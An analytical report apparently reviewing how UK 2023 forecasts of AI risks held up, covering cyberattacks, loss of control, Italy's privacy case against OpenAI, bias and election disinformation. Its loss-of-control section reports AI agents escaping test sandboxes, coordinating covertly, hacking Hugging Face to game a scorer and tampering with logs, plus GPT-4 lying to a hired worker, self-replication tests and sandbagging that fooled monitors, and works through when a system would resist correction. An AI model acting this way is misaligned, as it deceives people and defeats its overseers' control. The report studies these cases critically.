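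### What investigators found in real attacks

Attackers have adopted AI much less dramatically than the tests might suggest. Insurance Times reported that the NCSC's annual review of October 2025 found attackers had largely used AI to improve existing techniques. The review of November 2026, which covers the year to the end of August, reaches a similar conclusion. None of the AI use that the NCSC had observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary by the trade association techUK.

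In large organisations, 88% of incidents still began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of a valid account, a weakness in a public-facing application, or a weakness in a remote-access service (ITPro, *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*). AI can help with any of these, so attackers may have used it, but the usual precautions were still relevant to most incidents.

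The number of serious incidents did not obviously rise either. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and classed 80 incidents as nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. It had counted 204 the year before. Unless the NCSC changed its definition, this is a large fall, and it happened while AI models were becoming much better at hacking. An annual count can vary for many reasons, such as whether one flaw in a popular product affects dozens of organisations at once. But the fall is hard to reconcile with the simple view that better models quickly increase the number of serious attacks.

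Investigators may also be missing much of attackers' use of AI. Sophos warns that it often leaves no trace in the records they can examine. In one unusual case, the attackers had left their development software on a device that Sophos could inspect. Without that, the company might not have known they had used AI. It thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security firm can prove. It also describes the evidence for entirely new types of attack as "limited rather than absent", a slightly different conclusion from that of the NCSC, which found none. Sophos sells security products to more than 600,000 organisations and gains from concern about AI, but its point about missing evidence is sound.

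AI companies can see part of what investigators miss. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 67.3% of them, about 560, had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The figure covers only people Anthropic caught on its own service, so it doesn't measure what share of criminals use AI. Someone who asks a model to write malware also may not get a program that works or go on to use it.

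Whether Annex B was right about novel malware depends on what "novel" means. If it means a new program, criminals were evidently trying to write many of them with AI, and some of these probably worked. If it means a new kind of malware, the forecast has held up well, since the NCSC had seen no new class of attack by August 2026. The NCSC's findings also fit the wider forecast that, by 2025, generative AI would be more likely to amplify existing risks than create new ones.

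Officials expected AI to make scams and phishing more frequent and sophisticated. They were probably right about this too, but it is harder to check because nobody knows how many of these crimes there would have been without AI.

### Forecasts for 2028

In its newest and more specific forecast, the NCSC judges it "highly likely" that by 2028 criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, locking up a victim's data until the victim pays. On the official scale, "highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90%. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* and The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* both report the phrase correctly, although the latter's headline says "must expect". techUK's summary says such malware would "likely"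 be used, which on the official scale means only 55 to 75%. Because the press and trade groups do not follow the scale, the original phrase is worth checking.

In a separate judgement from June 2026, the NCSC used the weaker word "likely" for its forecast that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

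The NCSC considers China the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. It has seen Russian groups adapt and retrain open models instead of building new ones, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. In 2024 the NCSC thought the most advanced uses would require resources few attackers had, but saw a realistic possibility that open models would lower that requirement, as they now do. China and Russia have repeatedly denied carrying out such attacks.

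Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned at the launch on 3 November that the coming months could bring an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. He blamed organisations more than AI. He argued that for decades they had saved money by keeping old systems running and putting off improvements, and that attackers could now find the resulting weaknesses on a far larger scale. On this view, the risk depends on how quickly organisations replace neglected technology as well as on how good the models become.

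Defenders have begun to use the same models. techUK reports that the NCSC used frontier AI to search government code in a pilot called Project DROMOS and found hundreds of potential flaws. Someone still has to confirm and repair each one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government had announced in October £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national automated defence system, and £70 million for a centre to identify vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the economy.

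The forecast about ransomware will be easier to check than most of those from 2023, because an attack that stops a hospital or power station is hard to hide. Proving that the attack was "AI-powered" will be difficult. Investigators may have to show that AI helped to write the malware or operated it during the attack, and Sophos found that attackers rarely leave evidence of either.

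## Human control: the argument, the tests and the incidents

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter. It could happen without anyone wanting it, whereas people deliberately started most of the cyberattacks described so far, even if software did much of the work. In October 2023, the case for worrying about loss of control rested on an argument about future systems and a few early tests. Since then, AI agents have got out of a test at OpenAI and into another company's network.

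The UK government's discussion paper describes two ways humans could lose control of AI. People could hand over decisions to AI systems, or the systems could act to reduce human control. The two can combine, since a system that already runs a great deal has less to gain by force or deceit.

### Handing over decisions

On the first route, people give up control voluntarily, one decision at a time. The UK government pointed out that organisations were already using AI systems that caused unintended harm. Recommendation algorithms had increased the consumption of extremist content, and medical algorithms had misdiagnosed American patients and suggested the wrong prescriptions. Organisations still gave such systems more to do, often because the systems performed at least as well as people or cost less. Users also tend to trust AI too much, and surveys had found that many overestimated how reliable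 generative AI was.

Decisions handed over to software can be hard to take back. Suppose a bank has let software approve its loans for ten years. The staff who used to judge applications have left, and the bank's other systems depend on the software's output. The bank can still switch it off, but doing so has become harder every year. The UK government expected the same to happen across an economy that came to depend on AI. The AI systems might also have changed markets or infrastructure in ways that nobody understood well enough to undo safely. Society could then drift in a direction that harmed its long-term interests, even though no developer had intended it. Officials compared this to climate change, which is hard to stop even though many people recognise the problem.

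This route is easier to believe because it doesn't require a machine that disobeys. But it is hard to say when dependence has gone too far, because it comes in degrees and people live comfortably with a lot of it.

Some evidence suggests that the handover has begun. AISI examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools, and graded each by how much an agent could do through it. Between December 2024 and July 2025, more and more of the new interfaces let agents carry out transactions, such as cryptocurrency transfers, instead of only reading and analysing data. But AISI counted what developers published, so its findings do not show how much money agents moved or that the permission would be hard to withdraw.

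### Why a system might avoid correction

The second route requires an AI system that is both disposed to act in ways that reduce human control and able to succeed despite people's countermeasures.

Someone could create the disposition deliberately, for example by giving a system the goal of preserving itself. The UK government suggested that terrorists might do this, or people who regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. The claim that the disposition could arise by accident is more disputed, and the argument for it has two steps.

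The first step is the specification problem. Nobody can write exact instructions for being helpful without doing harm, as a programmer can for putting names in alphabetical order. Developers have to teach such goals through human judgements, and the model learns them only approximately. ChatGPT's wordiness came from a gap between what its developers intended and what it learned. Such a gap may not show up until the model meets a situation that its training did not cover. The government added that existing methods might not work on much more advanced systems, and that even with a perfect method people would still disagree about whose values to use.

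The second step explains why very different mistaken goals might lead to the same behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) argues in a footnote that a system will fail at its goal if it does not last long enough or cannot get the minimum resources it needs, even if the goal does not mention survival or resources. The best plans for most objectives therefore include gaining resources and avoiding interference. Researchers call this power-seeking, and it does not require hostility or any wish to live.

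Suppose, for example, that a system gets one point for finishing a task and nothing if people stop it first, and that there is a 20% chance they will. If it leaves them alone, it can expect 0.8 points. If it tries to disable their oversight, it gets one point if the attempt works and nothing if it fails, so trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. A system that chose its actions by points alone would accept correction while it was weak and resist it once it was strong enough, even though its goal had not changed.

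If AI systems choose in a similar way, good behaviour by weak ones is poor evidence that strong ones will behave well. In the example, engineers could make interference less likely to succeed, or raise the 80% threshold by penalising failed attempts. They could also award points for accepting correction, but they would then have to specify what counts as accepting it, which is the specification problem again.

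In 2023 British officials saw early signs of the relevant capabilities, but none sufficient to pose a significant risk. A companion chatbot built on GPT-3 had quickly gained its users' trust, and one user claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with an opinionated language model, and afterwards they agreed with its opinion considerably more often. Models could also keep up a consistent lie in simple games, and larger models lied more persuasively. Attachment to chatbots has since become common. AISI found that a third of British adults surveyed had used AI for emotional support or company within a year. When one companion service failed for part of a day, users posted on its forum at more than 30 times the usual rate, and many described symptoms of withdrawal. This shows that people can become dependent on a chatbot, but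 not that any system has exploited that dependence.

Even a manipulative system would be far from causing a catastrophe. The UK government wrote in Annex A to the discussion paper that, to pose an existential threat, AI systems would have to outpace the measures meant to contain them, gain control of critical systems, and avoid being switched off.

### Where sceptics disagree

Many sceptics in 2023 doubted that the necessary capabilities would arrive soon, or ever. UK government officials reported that many researchers, perhaps most of those outside the companies predicting it, did not expect AI to match people's general abilities within 20 years. The experts they consulted dated human-level AI anywhere from 2025 to 2070 to never. The officials also noted that many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it, and that independent experts could not inspect the models. Annex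 A itself argues in reply that a system need not match people at everything to be dangerous. It could be far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

The step from mistaken goals to power-seeking is also open to challenge. The theoretical results behind it concern agents that pursue a goal optimally. Language models learn to imitate human writing and then to please human raters, and it is far from obvious that they weigh up plans as such agents do. Developers also don't pick goals at random, so a result about most possible goals may not apply to the few they train for. However, researchers had already seen many cases of unintended goal-directed behaviour in the laboratory. Companies were also openly trying to build agents that would pursue goals over long periods, and the theory would become more relevant the more they succeeded.

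Others accepted that capable agents might arrive but thought they would be easy to control, because people own the data centres and can cut the power. Cutting the power works if people notice the problem in time, can do without the system, and know where it is running. The first route to losing control makes it harder to do without the system, and a system that could copy itself to other computers would be harder to locate.

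A last group doubted that anyone could judge how plausible such scenarios were, while some of their colleagues thought loss of control was the default result of current AI development. The doubt is reasonable, but it makes confident reassurance as hard to justify as confident alarm, and it is a good reason to test what AI systems do.

### The outside test of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and asked it to assess the model for power-seeking. ARC examined one form of power-seeking, whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. ARC's evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR.

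ARC turned GPT-4 into a simple agent that could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC investigated whether this agent, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to disrupt. It also tested the agent on separate tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open language model on a new server, and hiding traces of its activity.

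The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes GPT-4 as "ineffective" at replicating itself, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI rightly called this result preliminary. ARC, which ran the tests, could not give the model extra training for the tasks and did not have access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better.

Later that year Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied this more formally in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability to acquire resources, make copies and adapt to new difficulties. The released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version, so the caution about untested improvements had been justified. But *ARC Evals new report* records that they thought it "highly unlikely" that casual users of these models could come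 close to the threshold without further training of the models.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* asked people not to say that METR had "audited" GPT-4. It described the work as an informal pilot, done under a confidentiality agreement, with no formal expectation that the findings would affect OpenAI's decision to release the model. ARC would have had no right to tell the public if it had found something alarming.

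### The hired worker and the CAPTCHA

One episode from these tests became much better known than their conclusion. According to OpenAI's brief account, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, with a laugh, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told him that it had a vision impairment, and he gave it the answer.

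A reader could easily conclude that GPT-4 had thought of hiring a person, managed it alone and got past the barrier. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a fuller account by the testers, corrects all three impressions:

- **The plan came from the testers.** Their prompt told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it.
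- **A researcher helped.** The model had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the results in text. When the model got stuck at another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker knew how to solve them.
- **The attempt failed.** By the time GPT-4 had thanked the worker, given him five stars and added a 10% tip, the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher did not want to bother him again and ended the test.

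The testers deliberately helped the model past small obstacles because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond what existing models could do. That is a legitimate reason, but the help makes the episode a poor guide to what GPT-4 could do alone. In their later study, the testers stopped helping agents that got stuck.

GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, although the false name had already set it up to deceive. The lie achieved little, because the worker had opened the account and solved one CAPTCHA before he asked his question. It secured one more answer from a man who was being paid to help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later retelling, acknowledges the heavy human assistance but still concludes that GPT-4 was "fully capable of getting humans to do things for it". One obliging worker is not enough evidence for that. The episode better supports the narrower claim that GPT-4 produced a lie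 nobody had asked for when the truth might have got in the way of its assigned task.

### What the Bletchley round table concluded

At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the round table on loss of control. The UK government published her summary with those of the other chairs, but did not present it as British policy.

The participants found current AI systems "relatively easily controlled" because the systems needed people to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and had limited ability to act in the real world. ARC's results fit this description well. The participants expected future models to improve in all three respects.

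The participants judged that current models posed no existential risk, and thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But they did not have enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. These positions are compatible, and quoting only one makes the participants sound either complacent or alarmed.

The participants proposed rigorous testing in secure environments, and choosing as a society which decisions should never go to an AI system. They also thought it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some frontier development while safety research continued. This is a surprisingly strong suggestion, given that the meeting found existing systems easy to control. In the summary, it depends on governments being able to stop "bad actors" from getting round the restrictions. Scientists at another round table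 asked for "non-removable off switches".

### Self-replication and deliberate failure

The test results remained reassuring for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, failed the replication tasks in all 100 attempts, though it completed some of the intermediate steps.

AISI later found rapid improvement on RepliBench, its own benchmark for self-replication. The benchmark divides self-replication into stages: a model has to obtain a copy of its own parameters, obtain computing power, install the copy on those computers and keep it there. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying time on a cloud provider's computers. On the 11 evaluations AISI tracked, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

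The models were best at getting money and computing power and much weaker at installing and maintaining a copy. The tasks were also simplified, and in reality a model would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI therefore thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. But the second of the Bletchley round table's three reasons was already becoming weaker. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed a software task that would take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time.

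Tests can also understate what a model can do if the model deliberately underperforms, which is called "sandbagging". AISI found that models could sandbag when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitoring. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found none, although in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied largely on the models' written reasoning, so it would have missed a model that underperformed without writing about it.

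At the end of 2025, AISI had evidence that models were becoming more able to evade human control, but almost none that they were inclined to. It had seen no model try to copy itself or hide its abilities without being prompted to do so.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July.

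The agents were undergoing cybersecurity tests in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network. The company attributed the incident mainly to a research model it had never released.

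The first explanations were fairly mild. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI said the models had acted without malicious intent and only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". On this account, they had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a test called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the intrusion, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

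METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published a month later, on 26 August, was less reassuring. OpenAI had let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. They found that the agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the company noze.

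The investigators also revised their account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026) explains that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They spent the following days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs.

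At least one agent judged correctly, from the information available, that what was happening was wrong. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong, it describes another agent's activity as malicious, and the investigators report that it declined to take part. A word like "motive" is shorthand here for a pattern in what the agents wrote and did, and does not imply that they had feelings about it.

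The investigators had unusually good but limited access. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also redacted parts of the report, though the investigators said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' own records were not fully reliable. One commenter on LessWrong wanted a law requiring AI companies to admit investigators with the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

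### Resistance, cheating or poor containment

The incident most resembles the fear of 2023 in what the agents did to OpenAI's controls. They escaped their isolation, opened a channel that their developers had not authorised, and tried to alter records that people would use to check on them. These are all ways to reduce human control. But according to the investigators, the agents' target was the scoring program, not survival or independence. Evading oversight for a week to pass a test is very different from trying to escape it permanently.

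OpenAI's early explanation, that the agents were pursuing a test score too far, fits the 2023 argument rather well, even though it can sound reassuring. That argument required a system to have a mistaken goal, such as getting a high score instead of solving the problem, and to treat oversight as an obstacle to that goal, but not to hate people or want freedom. The agents in the ExploitGym incident met both conditions. Their behavior is much stronger evidence about disposition than GPT-4's lie to the worker, because the testers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, while nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face.

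The agents' job was to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards that would normally restrain them. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent that books travel or sorts invoices would break into anything.

There is also plenty of evidence for blaming the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. CyberScoop, citing the company's findings, reported that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

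If poor containment were the whole explanation, the remedy would be better ordinary security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives this view some support, claiming that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the behaviour. OpenAI has an interest in this claim, which is also hypothetical, but it is plausible because the tests ran without the usual protections. If true, it would also support the sceptics who think capable agents can be controlled. But their position assumes that companies will use the controls they have, and OpenAI did not respond adequately to weeks of warnings.

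OpenAI itself concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, and promised changes to how it trains models as well as to its networks. This seems right, because better security would have contained the agents but not stopped them from looking for a way to cheat. It is unknown whether new training will change that. METR has called for root cause investigations to establish whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether a developer's fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, and would need much deeper access than six days on site allows.

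The incident overturns the Bletchley round table's description of the AI systems of the time as "relatively easily controlled". All three reasons for that description had weakened badly within three years. People started the tests, but no one prompted the attack. The agents worked towards a goal for days, and their actions reached another company's network.

The attack was much further from the existential threat in Annex A. For a time, the agents outpaced the measures meant to contain them, which was the first of the three conditions. But they did not gain control of anything like a power grid or a military system, and they were running in OpenAI's research environment, where the company could shut them down once it understood what was happening. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot"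 and thought it might be the last. It is easy to accept that the attack was a warning, but whether it was the last depends on how quickly agents improve at avoiding detection, which cannot be judged from one incident.

One of the five scenarios for 2030 in the same annex is a closer match. In it, the UK government imagined agents that worked together, devised their own sub-goals, and hijacked data and computing resources to finish their tasks. Officials stressed that the scenarios were not predictions. The agents in this one came from open-source developers in the late 2020s, rather than from a leading company in 2026.

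OpenAI's planned remedies include more monitoring of the agents' written reasoning. At one minute per message, a person would need about 29 working weeks to read the 70,000 messages on the board, so other AI systems will probably have to do most of that monitoring. People would be relying on AI to detect when AI had gone wrong, which is itself a way of handing over control.

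## Other harms officials cited: privacy, disinformation and biological weapons

Officials in 2023 also worried about privacy, disinformation and biological weapons. The best evidence on privacy comes from a regulator's case against OpenAI, which produced detailed findings and a court judgment. Evidence on disinformation comes from incidents and studies of elections, and evidence on biological weapons comes from a few experiments that compared people who had help from AI with people who did not.

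### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that other users might also have seen paying users' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their cards. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there.

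The leak prompted the investigation, but the Garante objected mainly to how OpenAI had built ChatGPT and offered it to the public. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that eventually closed the case, lists four objections from March 2023 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law:

- OpenAI had not properly told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it was doing with the data.
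- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data. The GDPR allows such processing only on certain grounds, such as consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own rights do not outweigh.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.
- OpenAI intended the service for people over 13 but did nothing to check users' ages.

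The objection about accuracy was the hardest to deal with. In a statement reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the Garante said tests had confirmed that ChatGPT's information did not always match the facts. A company can correct a wrong address in a database by changing one entry, but a language model has no entry for each person, and nobody knows which parameters to change.

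On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. The table summarises those seven and what OpenAI reported doing about them.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Explain how it trains models on personal data, and let people read this before they register | Published a privacy policy and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
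| Let people object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT | Added a form for objections and deletion requests |
| Correct false information about people or, if this was technically impossible, erase their data | Was still researching correction, but accepted requests by email or form |
| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | Chose legitimate interest, and let users opt out |
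| Keep out users who gave their age as under 18 | Kept out under-13s, and let 13- to 17-year-olds in if they confirmed that a parent had agreed |

OpenAI reported these changes on 28 April, and Fortune (2023) confirmed that ChatGPT was available in Italy again that day. The Garante said OpenAI had also made some of the new information available to users outside Europe, according to ANSA (2023).

Within about four weeks, the order had therefore changed a product used around the world. But the changes were modest, since none of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw a model, and a child could get past the age check by entering a false date of birth. The two remaining conditions took longer. In September OpenAI chose the outside company Yoti to verify ages, partly with software that estimates age from a selfie. OpenAI also had to run a publicity campaign to tell Italians about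 the use of their data, and it placed notices in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them. The Garante complained that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it in advance, and thought the company's later proposals were unlikely to reach enough people.

### The fine and the court in Rome

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first under the GDPR for generative AI. According to the Garante's *ChatGPT, il Garante privacy chiude l’istruttoria* (2024), OpenAI had failed to report the leak to the authority, had trained ChatGPT on users' data before identifying a legal basis, had not been open enough about that training, and had not checked users' ages. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers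 and the internet.

OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said the €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the year, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI fined €15 million* (2024). That implies Italian revenue of less than €1 million.

OpenAI appealed to Rome's ordinary court, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it issued the fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

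Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, the data protection authority in the member state where a company has its main or only EU establishment is the company's main regulator and leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's base under this rule. The Garante had opened formal proceedings about three weeks earlier but did not decide the case until November.

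The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024, and it passed only the continuing ones to Ireland. The Tribunale di Roma disagreed. It followed an opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The opinion is not binding, but other countries' authorities had acted in line with it by sending their files on OpenAI to Ireland. The court also objected that the Garante's approach would require a judge to examine the violations in detail just to determine which authority could examine them.

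OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal, but the court ruled only on jurisdiction. It did not decide whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data lawfully, so the judgment neither clears OpenAI nor confirms the Garante's findings. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the ruling, misleadingly describes it as overturning "the substance" of the Garante's decision.

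Possibly nobody can now rule on what OpenAI did before 2024. According to PPC Land (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga think the judgment denies Italy jurisdiction without establishing that Ireland has it for conduct before the subsidiary was recognized. They also think other foreign companies could copy OpenAI by launching first and choosing a European base once regulators start to investigate. But a single judge made this ruling, and as of June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

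The leak is not in dispute, but an ordinary online shop could have had a similar one. The objections more specific to generative AI were about training data and false statements, and the Garante's fine did not cover false statements. The case is good evidence that a regulator could use an existing law to force quick changes to a chatbot, but much weaker evidence about whether the training was illegal.

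### Bias

Officials' concern about bias also began with training data, but much of the evidence came from older systems that score people instead of writing text. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". A year later Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* that software used to choose American patients for extra care used the cost of their care to measure how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients, so they had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. The UK government warned in its discussion paper that deleting race or sex from the data generally doesn't solve the problem, because a model can infer them from names and locations, and it described bias as a kind of alignment problem. The older cases are a good reason to test a chatbot for bias before it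 sorts job applications, but they can't show how biased it will be.

### The false explosion at the Pentagon

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads deliberately. The UK government expected generative AI to make it cheaper to produce, more realistic, and easier to tailor to one person. The government cited an experiment from the original GPT-3 paper, in which people could tell the model's news articles from human ones only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But it acknowledged that disinformation written by people was already cheap, so it is unclear how much difference a lower price would make.

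For example, on 22 May 2023 a picture of black smoke beside a building spread on Twitter with the claim that there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. Several accounts with paid verification badges shared it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department denied that anything had happened. The picture was probably AI-generated and not very good. The building did not look much like the Pentagon, and part of a fence merged into the pavement.

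The incident shows that a fake image can briefly affect a market, but AI may not have been essential. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one false sentence, with no picture, about explosions at the White House. American shares fell by about 1% before recovering, a larger drop than in 2023. In both cases traders reacted to what looked like a trusted source, which probably mattered more than the quality of the fake.

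*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. Most resulted from how people used the systems, with deliberate misuse a common cause, and most harmed someone other than the user. Deepfakes, for example, usually deceive or humiliate someone other than the person who made them. Rules that protect only a product's customers would therefore fail to cover many of the victims.

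These collections are poor evidence of how common each harm is. They contain what journalists and volunteers notice, and they count sudden events, so a slow loss of trust in the news would hardly appear. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible case. This is reasonable for classifying kinds of harm, but it would exaggerate an estimate of the damage.

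### AI in the elections of 2024

More people were due to vote in 2024 than in any previous year, and many forecasters expected AI to disrupt the elections. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of experts.

Two early cases seemed to support this. Days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party appeared to discuss rigging the vote, and his party came second. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary, which Biden won easily. Nobody has shown that the Slovak recording changed the result, though people still cite it as the deepfake that swung an election. The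 parties were close enough in the polls for either to win without it.

After the elections, researchers found far less AI-made disinformation than forecast. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Stockwell et al., 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, identified only 27 pieces of viral AI-generated content in the British, French and European Parliament elections. It found no evidence that these had changed a result. Meta said that AI content on politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections that year. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found generative AI in about 6% of the false claims it had collected about the US election.

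In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in a collection by the magazine *Wired*. Half involved no intention to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-generated presenters to avoid arrest. Most of the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI, by hiring an actor or editing a video. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. People who want to believe something about a politician do not need a convincing fake, and they already have more false stories than they can read.

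All of these counts probably miss some fakes. Researchers cannot see most private messages, fact-checkers rate only a small part of what people post, and the best fakes may pass as genuine. Measuring the effect on votes is harder still, because researchers have no comparable electorate that did not see the fakes. A shift of half a percentage point could decide a close election but would fall within the ordinary error of opinion polls. The studies are therefore strong evidence that deepfakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections, but they cannot rule out small effects.

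### Why AI can persuade people without changing elections

Experiments give a very different impression of AI's influence. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, released *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. They found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations matter because participants may say they have changed their minds just to be agreeable, but most will not give away money for that reason.

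An earlier study by the same lead author, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), suggests how the models persuade people. It tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and training or instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A chatbot can produce relevant claims faster than any canvasser, and the person talking to it has no time to check each one.

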